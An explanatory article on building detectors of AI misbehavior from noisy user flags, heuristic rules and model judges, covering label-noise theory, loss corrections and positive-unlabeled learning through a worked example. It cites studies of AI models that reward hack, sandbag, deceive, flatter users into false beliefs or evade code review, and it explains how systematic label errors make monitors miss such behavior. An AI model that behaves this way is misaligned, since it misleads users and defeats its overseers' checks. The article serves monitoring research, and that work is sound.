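# Training detectors of AI misbehavior from user flags, complaints and heuristic rules

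## What a misbehavior detector learns from, and how its labels go wrong

A misbehavior detector is a model that scores an AI system's output for a specific kind of misbehavior, such as deceiving a user or cheating on a programming task. Developers use the scores to choose conversations for human review, block outputs, estimate how often a behavior occurs, or penalize it when training the AI system. They usually build a detector by supervised learning, which means gathering past cases, labeling each one as misbehavior or not, and training a model to reproduce the labels. The labels are the model's only definition of misbehavior, so it can learn mistakes that recur in them.

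A detector for a chatbot usually reads the text of the conversation. A detector for an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files, reads a record of the commands, the edits, their results and sometimes the model's written reasoning. In METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of agent runs from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) but made little difference for reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by exploiting the task or its grader. METR suspects that this is because a reward hack has to appear in the code, while sandbagging often leaves no trace in the output. A detector can also read a model's internal states, the numbers that the network computes as it produces each word. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes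 one that scores a coding model's work for cheating before the model has finished writing it.

Sometimes a detector's input doesn't contain enough information to determine the correct label. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a language model that saw the task description, the agent's transcript and the final outcome, and had to decide whether each run was a reward hack. It was right 36.4% of the time, missed 65% of the real exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The final labels were also based on evidence outside the transcript, including the grader's source code.

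### Why checked labels are scarce

The true label of a case is whether the misbehavior occurred, under a stated definition. Nobody can look that up, so the best available substitute is a checked label, which a careful reviewer assigns after going through the evidence. This takes time. METR's dataset has 10,919 agent runs, of which contractors and staff reviewed 2,690. METR presumes the other 8,229 are benign and expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That would be about 490 mislabeled runs, compared with 103 confirmed examples of models reward hacking without being prompted to. METR also searched its existing runs for sandbagging, found none, and had to instruct a model to produce it.

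Labeling deception poses a further problem that adding reviewers would not solve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome, so a reviewer needs to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do. A model that developers have trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice misleads her, but it may be acting on reflex. In another example, a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's model, as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini assured the President that all was secure, but it included stage directions about its own posture and voice, which looks more like fiction writing than an attempt to fool anybody. And when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that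 it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise afterwards. They read this as a changed belief, in which case its false statements about its identity were honest. They conclude that the field lacks the confidently labeled examples needed to test a deception detector.

Acts that leave evidence in a file are easier to label. Jiang and colleagues had people audit 305 of their labels for cheating on code, with help from a language model, and the auditors agreed with 97% of them. So the shortage of reliable labels is worst where the definition of misbehavior depends on intent.

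### Four substitutes for a checked label

Because checked labels are scarce, developers and researchers train on proxy signals, which are easy to record and stand in for the behavior of interest. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same practice in medicine, criminal justice and child welfare. For instance, a model meant to assess medical need may in practice predict the cost of care.

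User flags are the most plentiful source of labels. A flag is a user's report, complaint or negative rating of a particular output. The user took part in the interaction, but may be unable to tell whether the AI misbehaved, or may have flagged the output for some other reason.

Public complaints tend to be more detailed than a thumbs-down and to come from less typical users. *There are two distinct safety problems with handing off alignment research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, complains of sloppy work and overselling by Anthropic's models. Its author adds that their long autonomous runs on hard tasks with difficult-to-check results probably make such misbehavior more common or more visible.

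Heuristic rules are automatic tests. METR searched its runs for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and followed up on anomalous scores. Jiang and colleagues used a rule to label runs as innocent. If a run failed the visible tests and left the test file alone, it went into the training data as innocent without anyone judging it. The rule labeled 36,661 runs this way. Rules take little effort to apply, but they repeat their mistakes every time. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes labels from such sources as potentially "both noisy and systematically biased".

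Model judges are language models prompted to label or score other outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card describes a large-scale pilot of this method, in which the company regenerated the last turn of real conversations with the new model and labeled the results automatically. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 coding sessions by the research lab Transluce, shows how much work a judge can take. A language model drafted a rubric from a description of the behavior and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers rewrote it by hand where needed. They ran the judge on 100 random sessions, checked cases it had marked severe, and compared its verdicts with a small hand-labeled set. Then they had another model argue against every severe verdict, reviewed the disagreements, and revised the rubric again. They report that omissions were still hard to catch,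 since proving that an agent never did something requires reading the entire transcript.

### False accusations, missed cases and two kinds of noise

A label can wrongly mark an innocent case as misbehavior (a false accusation) or real misbehavior as innocent (a missed case). The rates of these two errors are often very different. In the extreme, every accusation is correct and all the errors are missed cases, which *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) treats as "one-sided label noise". A team comes close to this when it confirms each accusation carefully and labels everything else "innocent".

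The pattern of labeling errors matters at least as much as their number. An error is random noise if it has nothing to do with what the transcript contains, as when a reviewer reads a transcript correctly but clicks the wrong button. Noise is systematic when a certain kind of misbehavior repeatedly goes unflagged because of its nature. For example, a chatbot might flatter a user and confirm a false belief, and the pleased user might give it a thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in feedback data from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions.

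Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, formally distinguish random from systematic label noise. Under random noise, the chance of an error is P(ỹ | y), where ỹ is the recorded label and y is the true one, so it depends only on the true label. The error rate may be 2% for innocent cases and 60% for guilty ones, as long as each rate is the same for every kind of conversation. Under systematic noise, the chance is P(ỹ | y, x), so it also depends on x, the content of the case. A detector takes x as its input, so it can learn a systematic error as readily as it learns the misbehavior. Random errors give it no rule to extend to new cases, but they still do harm, because large neural networks can memorize individual wrong labels and then do worse on new data. Training objectives called noise-robust losses aim to limit that damage. Song and colleagues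 cite reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

Most sources of labels mix the two kinds of error. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) notes that some of crowd workers' errors are slips, while others are concentrated on examples that are hard for any person to classify. Terminology varies between papers. Many call labels "noisy not at random" when the errors depend on content, but Diochnos reserves that phrase for errors that an adversary chooses, and calls ordinary content-dependent errors "noisy at random".

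### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 chatbot conversations, 100 contain misbehavior. Users flag 40 of those 100 and 198, or 2%, of the other 9,900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| No misbehavior | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 238 | 9,762 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all cases in which the misbehavior occurs, is 1%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 17% (40 of 238). Recall, the share of real cases that were flagged, is 40% (40 of 100). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.24 here. Some papers report error rates instead. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as misbehavior monitors, uses the miss rate, or one minus recall (60% here), and the false alarm rate, the share of cases without misbehavior that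 the monitor flags (2% here).

Accuracy is a nearly useless measure at this base rate. The flags are correct for 97.4% of conversations, but a rule that never flags a conversation would be correct for 99%.

If a detector is trained on these flags, 83% of its "misbehavior" examples are wrong, compared with only 0.6% of its "innocent" examples. But the "innocent" examples include 60 of the 100 real cases of misbehavior. The flags are still informative, because a flagged conversation is about 27 times as likely to contain misbehavior as an unflagged one. How much a detector can learn from them depends on whether the 198 false accusations and the 60 missed cases are random or have something in common.

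The same flags are also unreliable for evaluating a detector. Scored against them, a perfect detector that picks out the 100 real cases and nothing else would appear to have a precision of 40% and a recall of 17%. A detector that reproduced the users' flags exactly, mistakes included, would score 100% on both.

AUC, the remaining common measure, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Scoring a flag as 1 and no flag as 0 gives the flags in the example an AUC of 0.69. The choice of which pairs to compare can affect AUC. Jiang and colleagues compare only runs on the same programming problem, so that a detector can't raise its AUC by recognizing which problems tend to lead to cheating.

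AUC does not change with the base rate, and precision changes a great deal. With base rate b, recall r and false alarm rate f,

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f).

With r still at 40% and f at 2%, 69% of flags would be correct if one conversation in ten contained misbehavior, but only about 2% would be correct if one in a thousand did. Real base rates lie toward the low end of that range. Transluce found severe cases of each of two kinds of misbehavior in a little under 2% of public coding sessions. Sharma and colleagues estimated that even the most common severe problem in their study occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

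A detector with an excellent AUC can therefore still produce mostly false alarms. METR's best monitors reached an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, and caught 80% to 90% of real cases at a false alarm rate of 5%. On the 10,000 conversations above, that performance would produce 80 to 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, a precision of about 15%. AUC and precision can even rank detectors in opposite orders. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), where 503 of 4,200 decisions were violations, monitors built on two language models had an AUC of 0.96 and precisions of 0.72 and 0.74. A simpler numerical gate had a lower AUC of 0.90 but a precision of 0.98.

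### Three questions about any label

"Noisy labels" can refer to several problems that need different remedies. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish errors in measuring an outcome from outcomes that are never observed. Their distinctions also apply to AI misbehavior, where they raise three questions.

If we take the definition of misbehavior as settled, a label is wrong when it doesn't match the facts. The 198 false accusations and 60 missed cases are errors of this kind, and carefully reviewing each conversation again would correct them.

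A label can be accurate and still not identify the behavior a detector should learn. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program fails, but another test still fails. A dataset that labels successful exploits will record this run as negative. Jiang and colleagues point out that the agent did the same thing as in a run where the remaining tests pass. The negative label is misleading about the agent's conduct, but re-checking would not change it because the exploit did fail. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier work on risk assessment in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what would still be worrying. For example, a perfect predictor of thumbs-down ratings would still miss the flattery that users enjoy.

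Labels also depend on which cases people looked at. METR found its natural examples of reward hacking through odd scores, keywords and some automated classification, and then had people confirm them. The confirmed labels may all be correct, but they cover only cheating that those searches can find, and METR warns that their frequency does not measure the base rate. This may partly explain why its monitors did so well from transcripts when the model in the *BenchShield* test did so badly. The mix of users in the data matters too. In Transluce's study, a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of agents evading review, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules about code review.

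In the worked example, a team that reviewed all 238 flags would clear the 198 conversations that were flagged wrongly and keep 40 correct labels. It would still miss the other 60 cases of misbehavior. To find those, it would have to read the conversations that nobody complained about, and about one in 163 of them would contain misbehavior.

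## What theory guarantees when label errors are random

A detector can learn to rank conversations correctly from flags that are mostly wrong, as long as the errors are random and there are enough flags. The proofs assume class-conditional noise, which means random errors with a separate rate for each true label. For flags, the two rates are the users' miss rate m and false alarm rate f, which are 0.60 and 0.02 in the worked example. Under this assumption, users miss blatant lies as often as subtle ones.

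Real users are unlikely to meet that condition. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes class-conditional noise as an approximation that suits some cases, such as dog breeds so alike that non-experts confuse them in any photograph. For user flags, the theoretical results are best read as an upper limit on what training can achieve.

### Why the ranking survives

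Let p(x) be the chance that a conversation with content x contains misbehavior, and g(x) the chance that users flag it. Users may flag real misbehavior, or they may flag an innocent conversation by mistake, so

g(x) = (1 − m)·p(x) + f·(1 − p(x)) = f + (1 − m − f)·p(x).

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove a more general version of this equation in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. In the example, g(x) = 0.02 + 0.38·p(x). A conversation has a 2% chance of a flag if it certainly contains no misbehavior, 21% if the chance of misbehavior is 50%, and 40% if misbehavior is certain. When m + f is less than 1, g(x) rises with p(x), so sorting conversations by their chance of a flag also sorts them by their chance of misbehavior. If m + f equals 1, flags carry no information. Above 1, the order reverses because users flag conversations without misbehavior more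 often than conversations with it.

Cross entropy, the usual training objective, penalizes a detector by the negative log of the probability it gave to the recorded label. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network minimizes this penalty by outputting g(x). A team can therefore train on the flags as if they were correct and still get the right ranking. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues present their analysis in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) as a justification for this apparently crude practice.

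The cutoff for raising an alarm does have to change. No conversation in the example has more than a 40% chance of a flag, so a detector with the usual cutoff of 50% would never raise an alarm. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows that the most accurate cutoff is (1 − m + f)/2. In the example that is 0.21, the chance of a flag when p(x) is one half. A team can get the same effect during training by giving mistakes on flagged conversations a weight of 0.79 and mistakes on unflagged ones a weight of 0.21. For teams that don't know m and f, Natarajan and colleagues suggest tuning the weight by cross-validation, which means trying several values on data held back from training.

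Accuracy may be the wrong goal for rare misbehavior. An alternative is the balanced error, the average of a detector's miss rate and false alarm rate. The cutoff that minimizes it is the overall flag rate, 2.38% in the example, so it can be set without knowing m or f. That cutoff corresponds to a 1% chance of misbehavior, so the detector would raise an alarm on every conversation more suspicious than average, probably far too many for people to review.

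### Correcting the loss

A loss function turns a detector's output and a label into a penalty, and training searches for the detector with the lowest average penalty. Write L₁ for the penalty on some output if the conversation contains misbehavior, and L₀ for the penalty if it doesn't. With flags, nobody knows which of the two applies. Natarajan and colleagues replace them with a penalty A for flagged conversations and a penalty B for unflagged ones, and choose A and B so that the errors cancel on average:

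(1 − m)·A + m·B = L₁

f·A + (1 − f)·B = L₀

The top equation covers conversations with misbehavior, which users flag with probability 1 − m. The bottom one covers innocent conversations. Solving the pair gives

A = ((1 − f)·L₁ − m·L₀) / (1 − m − f)

B = ((1 − m)·L₀ − f·L₁) / (1 − m − f).

In the example, A is 2.58·L₁ − 1.58·L₀ and B is 1.05·L₀ − 0.05·L₁. Averaged over the flags that a guilty conversation might receive, the penalty is 0.4·A + 0.6·B, which equals L₁. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased. For any fixed detector, the average corrected loss over flagged data approaches the average ordinary loss over true labels.

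Patrini and colleagues extend this method to any number of classes and call it backward correction. They arrange the error rates in a matrix T, with a row for each true label and a column for each recorded label, and multiply the list of losses by the inverse of T. They also propose forward correction, which adjusts the prediction instead of the loss. If a detector outputs u as the chance of misbehavior, the implied chance of a flag is f + (1 − m − f)·u, and training compares that chance with whether the user flagged the conversation. In the example, the loss is −log(0.02 + 0.38·u) for a flagged conversation and −log(0.98 − 0.38·u) for an unflagged one.

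Forward correction guarantees only that the best detector is the same as with true labels, whereas backward correction preserves the average loss of every detector. But forward correction avoids inverting T, which can be numerically unstable, and it did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments.

Both corrections need more data than training on true labels would. The corrected penalties are larger and can be negative, so their average varies more from sample to sample, and part of Natarajan and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − m − f). The extra data needed is easier to calculate for a team that knows m and f exactly and wants only the base rate, which it can estimate as (flag rate − 0.02)/0.38. With 10,000 conversations, the standard error is 0.40 percentage points, compared with 0.10 points if the team had true labels. About 615 true labels would give an equally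 precise estimate to the one from 10,000 conversations with flag data.

The assumed error rates also have to be accurate. If users flag 2.2% of innocent conversations and the team assumes 2%, the same formula puts the base rate at 1.5% instead of 1%. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need to know these rates the bottleneck in using such methods in practice.

The rates can be estimated from checked labels, but Patrini and colleagues use the noisy labels alone. If some conversations certainly contain misbehavior, users flag them at a rate of 1 − m, so m can be estimated from the highest flag chance that a well-trained model predicts. This depends on having such clear-cut cases. Suppose m is 0.60, but even the most blatant conversations are only 80% likely to contain misbehavior. The highest flag chance would then be 32% instead of 40%, and the estimate of m would be 0.68. Patrini and colleagues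 found that this estimation step was what kept their method from near-perfect robustness.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) raise a different objection in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. The forward-corrected penalty is still lowest at u = 1 for a flagged conversation and at u = 0 for an unflagged one. A network large enough to memorize its training data can reach both, and it then ends up where it would have without any correction. The guarantees apply to the best detector on unlimited data, so they don't rule out a network memorizing the errors in a finite sample.

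### Losses that need no error rates

Some losses tolerate random errors without any correction. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its penalties for all the possible labels add up to a constant C, whatever the detector outputs. With two labels, that means L₁ + L₀ = C. Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, the same for guilty and innocent conversations. A detector whose average loss on true labels is R then has an average loss on noisy labels of

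(1 − e)·R + e·(C − R) = e·C + (1 − 2e)·R.

The term e·C is the same for every detector. As long as e is below one half, the detector with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on true labels, and finding it doesn't require knowing e. With k classes and errors spread evenly among them, the limit on e rises to (k − 1)/k, or 90% for ten classes.

Mean absolute error is symmetric. Its penalty is 2 − 2u_y, where u_y is the probability the detector gives to the recorded label, so the penalties for the two labels always sum to 2. Cross entropy, −log u_y, has no upper limit, so a single wrong label can produce a very large penalty. Ghosh and colleagues compared the two on IMDB film reviews, sorted into two classes. When they flipped 30% of the training labels at random, accuracy on correctly labeled reviews fell from 88% to 65% with cross entropy and to 74% with mean absolute error.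 On handwritten digits with 60% of labels wrong, accuracy was 59% with cross entropy and 98% with mean absolute error.

User flags have very unequal error rates, so they call for a theorem with stricter conditions. Ghosh and colleagues' version for class-conditional noise adds two conditions. Some detector must achieve zero loss on the true labels, and within each class the correct label must be more common than any particular wrong one. The worked example violates the second condition because users leave 60% of real misbehavior unflagged. If a conversation has probability g of being flagged and the detector outputs u, the average mean absolute error is 2g + 2u·(1 − 2g), which is lowest at u = 0 whenever g is below one half. Since g never exceeds 0.40 in the example, the best detector under this nominally robust loss outputs zero for every conversation.

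Xu, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *L_DMI*, describe the same failure with a careless annotator who knows that most medical images are benign and marks 90% of the malignant ones as benign too. Their solution starts from a two-by-two table of the detector's verdicts against the recorded labels. If the four shares in the table are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the loss is

−log |ad − bc|.

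Class-conditional errors multiply ad − bc by 1 − m − f, which shifts the loss by the same constant for every detector. In the example, ad − bc for a perfect detector is 0.0099 against true labels and 0.0038 against the flags. For a detector that never raises an alarm, it is 0, so the loss is infinite. The method works without known error rates, even when users miss most of the misbehavior. However, it can't distinguish a detector from its exact opposite, because both get the same loss. It also doesn't prevent memorization. A network that reproduced every flag in its training set would reach 0.023, far above the perfect detector's 0.0038.

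Mean absolute error can train networks slowly even when the labels are correct. Zhang and Sabuncu trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, without adding label errors. With mean absolute error, accuracy peaked at 38.3% over 2,000 passes through the data, while cross entropy reached 39.9% after seven passes. The difference arises because cross entropy weights each example in proportion to 1/u_y, where u_y is the probability the network gives to the example's label. A label given a probability of 1% therefore counts 100 times as much as it does under mean absolute error, which weights all examples equally. Such a label may be wrong, or it may belong to a hard example that the network still has to learn.

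Generalized cross entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu propose as a compromise, has a setting q between 0 and 1:

L_q = (1 − u_y^q) / q.

The formula approaches cross entropy as q approaches 0, and at q = 1 it is mean absolute error up to a constant factor. At q = 0.7, a label to which the model assigns a probability of 1% counts about four times as much as it would at q = 1. The penalties for the two labels no longer sum to a constant, but their sum stays between 1.10 and 1.43. Zhang and Sabuncu use such bounds to derive a limit on how much uniform noise can worsen the result.

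On the flags in the worked example, this compromise avoids the collapse seen with mean absolute error. With q = 0.7, the output that minimizes the loss is about 0.21 where the flag chance is 40%, and close to zero where it is 2%. The outputs keep the same ranking, but they are no longer probabilities of a flag. This problem is worse with fully symmetric losses. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) explains that class probabilities can't be recovered from the detector that minimizes such a loss, which makes these losses a poor choice for a system that must pass uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

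### Convex losses and linear detectors

The argument that random label errors preserve the ranking relies on a network flexible enough to represent g(x). Many simple detectors are linear, which means they score a case by a weighted sum of its features. Developers usually train them with a convex loss because any minimum training finds is then global.

Long and Servedio proved, in Menon and colleagues' 2016 summary, that linear detectors that minimize a convex potential can end up close to random guessing, even when both label error rates are the same. A convex potential is a convex penalty that shrinks toward zero as a score moves further to the correct side of the boundary and keeps growing as it moves further to the wrong side. A wrong label on an easy case, far from the boundary, therefore produces a very large penalty, and training may tilt the boundary to reduce it. The tilted boundary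 then misclassifies harder cases close to it, even though their labels are mostly right. The result concerns worst-case datasets, so it doesn't imply that every linear detector fails on noisy flags.

Flexible networks largely avoid this problem, but they are prone to the memorization that Zhang and Sabuncu warn about. For linear detectors, the options are losses that the theorem doesn't cover, and each has a drawback. A symmetric loss that is never negative can't be convex, so training may stop at a poor local minimum. The unhinged loss, a straight line, is symmetric and convex but has no lower limit. Natarajan and colleagues' correction of the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross entropy) stays convex but also has no lower limit. Training with either of these two losses therefore requires limiting the size of the detector's weights.

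### What newer losses add

Recent work has mostly tried to combine the tolerance of symmetric losses with the speed of cross entropy. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) uses a looser requirement called asymmetry. If one label is more common than any other for a given kind of case, an asymmetric loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on that label. The paper's losses add two terms, one that raises the probability of the recorded class while lowering the others, and one that compares the recorded class with each alternative separately. The table gives test accuracy in percent for BEF, one of the paper's two losses, on five image tasks.

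| Training labels | Cross entropy | Generalized cross entropy | BEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 80% uniform errors added | 19.2 | 26.3 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent errors added | 41.8 | 41.9 | 59.2 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst set of human labels | 61.8 | 75.3 | 82.0 |
| WebVision, images from web searches | 65.5 | 69.9 | 72.2 |
| Clothing1M, a million clothing photos | 68.0 | 69.1 | 70.0 |

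The gain over cross entropy is 45 percentage points with heavy artificial noise but only 2 on Clothing1M, where the errors are real. Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 predates Hu and Ma's work, since an earlier asymmetric loss had already reached 64.2% on that task.

These benchmarks also differ from misbehavior detection because they are all image tasks with ten or more classes, and none tests a rare class that people usually overlook. In the worked example, even cases that are certainly misbehavior are more often unflagged than flagged, so an asymmetric loss is again lowest for a detector that never raises an alarm.

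Better losses haven't eliminated memorization either. Hu and Ma show that under several kinds of noise, accuracy with generalized cross entropy and another robust loss levels off or falls late in training, as the network starts to fit the wrong labels. The losses also have settings that someone must choose, and Ding, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness*, describe finding good values for each new dataset as difficult and time-consuming. They train a second model to pick a value for each example. The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of loss. Hu and Ma raised the accuracy of their second loss, BQF, from 81.1% to 84.2% on one CIFAR-10 task by tuning it to that task.

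### Scoring a detector against flags

A team choosing between losses or settings has to test the resulting detectors, often on more flags. Under class-conditional noise, the AUC of a detector against flags has an exact relation to its AUC against true labels. Let α be the share of flagged conversations that are innocent, and β the share of unflagged conversations that contain misbehavior. The 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues proves that

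AUC against flags = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2.

This follows from comparing the detector's scores for one flagged and one unflagged conversation, each drawn at random. With probability (1 − α)(1 − β), the flagged one contains misbehavior and the unflagged one doesn't, so the chance that the detector scores the flagged one higher is its true AUC. With probability αβ, only the unflagged one contains misbehavior, and the chance is one minus the true AUC. In all other pairs, both conversations contain misbehavior or neither does. Because label errors are random, the scores of such a pair are unrelated to which conversation was flagged, so the chance is one half. Adding these chances, each weighted by the probability of its case, gives the formula.

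In the worked example, α is 198/238, or 0.832, and β is 60/9,762, or 0.006. A detector with a true AUC of 0.90 therefore scores 0.162 × 0.90 + 0.419, or about 0.565. Someone who judged it by the flags would conclude that it was barely better than guessing. A perfect detector would score only 0.581. Most of the shrinkage comes from the low base rate. With the same users and the same error rates, but misbehavior in one conversation out of ten, the scores would be much higher:

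| True AUC | Against flags, base rate 1% | Against flags, base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 | 0.549 | 0.688 |
| 0.90 | 0.565 | 0.750 |
| 0.95 | 0.573 | 0.782 |
| 1.00 | 0.581 | 0.813 |

Flags can still show which of two detectors is better, because the formula preserves their order. Menon and colleagues prove that balanced error follows the same formula. They also prove that it is the only weighting of the miss rate and false alarm rate whose value against flags is a linear function of its true value at all noise rates. Precision against flags also ranks detectors in the same order as true precision, because it equals f + (1 − m − f) × true precision, or 0.02 + 0.38 × true precision in the example.

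Random label errors can reverse the F1 ranking of two detectors. Suppose one detector raises 100 alarms, of which 50 are correct, and another raises 300, of which 98 are correct. Their true F1 scores are 0.50 and 0.49, but measured against the flags they would be about 0.12 and 0.16. If a team knows α and β, it can solve the AUC formula for the true AUC.

Real differences between detectors shrink along with the scores, which makes them hard to measure. Detectors with true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.95 differ by only 0.008 when scored against the flags. With 238 flags, the standard error of each score is about 0.02. Testing both detectors on the same conversations cancels some of the sampling error, but cutting the standard error to 0.004 would take about 25 times as many flags.

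The formula can also be used to test the assumption that label errors are random. If the errors in the example are random, no detector can score above 0.581 against fresh flags, except through sampling error. A detector that scored 0.70 would have to be picking up something in the conversations, besides misbehavior, that leads users to flag them.

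## What theory shows when label errors follow a pattern

When label errors depend on the content of a conversation, collecting more flags makes a detector better at predicting flags, and it may get no better at finding misbehavior. The formula for the chance of a flag still applies, but the miss rate and the false alarm rate now vary with the content x. In the 2016 paper by Menon and colleagues, it takes the form

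g(x) = (1 − m(x))·p(x) + f(x)·(1 − p(x)).

A flexible network trained on enough flags converges on g(x) here too. That was enough to rank conversations correctly when m and f were constant, but when they vary, a high g(x) may mean that misbehavior is likely, or that conversations of this kind annoy people even when the AI hasn't misbehaved.

### The worked example with a pattern

Suppose that in 500 of the 9,900 innocent conversations, the chatbot correctly refuses a request and the user resents it. These correct refusals draw 158 of the 198 false flags. Of the 100 conversations with misbehavior, 50 contain flattering falsehoods, which please users and draw only 2 flags. The other 50 contain offenses that users notice and draw 38 flags.

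| Kind of conversation | Number | Flags | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticeable offenses | 50 | 38 | 76% |
| Correct refusals | 500 | 158 | 32% |
| Flattering falsehoods | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Other innocent conversations | 9,400 | 40 | 0.4% |
| Total | 10,000 | 238 | 2.4% |

All the totals match the original example, so the overall miss rate is still 60% and the false alarm rate 2%. But a perfect predictor of flags now ranks correct refusals above flattering falsehoods. A reviewer working down its list would read 500 correct refusals before reaching the first falsehood. If a developer penalized the chatbot in proportion to these scores, the penalty for a correct refusal would be about eight times the penalty for a flattering falsehood.

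More data makes this ranking more certain. With 10,000 conversations, the standard error of the estimated flag rate is about 2 percentage points for refusals and 3 for falsehoods. With a million, the standard errors fall to 0.2 and 0.3 points, and the estimates are close to 32% and 4%.

Correcting for the average error rates doesn't help either. The formula (g − 0.02)/0.38, which recovers the chance of misbehavior when errors are random, gives 78% for a correct refusal and 5% for a flattering falsehood. It also gives 195% for a noticeable offense, which is impossible and is therefore evidence that the error rates aren't constant.

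Testing on fresh flags would favor the wrong detector, because the flag predictor has an AUC of 0.90 against flags, while a perfect detector of misbehavior has only 0.58. Against true labels, the flag predictor's AUC is 0.97, because it ranks falsehoods above the 9,400 other innocent conversations. That score depends on two flags that users gave to falsehoods. If users had given them to noticeable offenses instead, the predictor would rank falsehoods last and its AUC would be 0.50.

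### Flags as positive-unlabeled data

Reviewing all 238 flags would leave 40 confirmed ones. These would be positive-unlabeled data, meaning a set of known positive cases and a large remainder that may be positive or negative. With f(x) at zero, the chance of a confirmed flag is

g(x) = e(x)·p(x).

Here e(x) = 1 − m(x) is the reporting propensity, the chance that users flag a conversation with content x if it contains misbehavior.

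Flags can only be used to estimate the product of p(x), the share of conversations that contain misbehavior, and e(x), the share of those that users flag. Suppose users correctly flag 4% of some kind of conversation. All of these conversations may contain misbehavior, with users flagging 4% of them, or only 5% may contain misbehavior, with users flagging 80% of those. Both possibilities produce the same flags in any amount of data, so no algorithm can distinguish them from flags alone. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) makes this point about unlabeled cases in general. Since e(x) can't exceed 1, the flags do set a minimum for p(x), so the base rate in the example could be anywhere from 4% to 100%.

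Allowing for false flags adds another unknown. Zhang and Sugiyama (2021), in *Approximating Instance-Dependent Noise via Instance-Confidence Embedding*, point out that if a model of the errors can turn one confident prediction into a different one, the classifier underneath can output anything and still fit the labels. Their method gives each training example a single number that can weaken a prediction but can't change which label is most likely.

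Removing false flags would fix the ranking in the example, because each kind of conversation there is either all misbehavior or all innocent. Real detectors often can't determine from the text whether a claim is false. Suppose half the flattering conversations of one kind contain a falsehood and users report 4% of those falsehoods, while a tenth of blunt conversations contain an offense and users report 76% of those offenses. With no false flags, the flag rates are 2% and 7.6%, so the blunt conversations rank higher even though they are a fifth as likely to contain misbehavior.

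### What a constant propensity buys

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, state that progress is impossible without some assumption about which positive cases receive labels. They assume that the propensity is a constant c, so that the labeled cases are a random sample of all positive ones. Then

p(x) = g(x)/c.

A team can rank cases by g(x) without knowing c, but it has to estimate c to get probabilities or a base rate. Elkan and Noto recommend averaging the trained model's output over labeled cases held back from training. If their content makes these cases certain to be positive, g(x) equals c for each one. In a simulation where one positive case in five had a label, averaging over 20 labeled cases estimated c at 0.193. The base rate is the share of all cases that have labels, divided by c.

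The certainty condition is a second assumption, needed even when the propensity is constant. Bekker and colleagues explain that either a low base rate or a low c can account for the same missing labels. In the example, 40 confirmed flags fit a base rate of 1% with c at 0.40, or a base rate of 0.5% with c at 0.80. Assuming that some kind of case is certainly positive makes it possible to tell which pair is correct.

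With the patterned flags, this method underestimates the base rate even though every confirmed flag is correct. The average of g(x) over the 40 flagged cases is 0.72, because 38 of them are noticeable offenses. The method therefore estimates a base rate of 0.55%, or 55 cases instead of 100, and gives each flattering falsehood a 5.5% chance of being misbehavior.

### When the propensity varies

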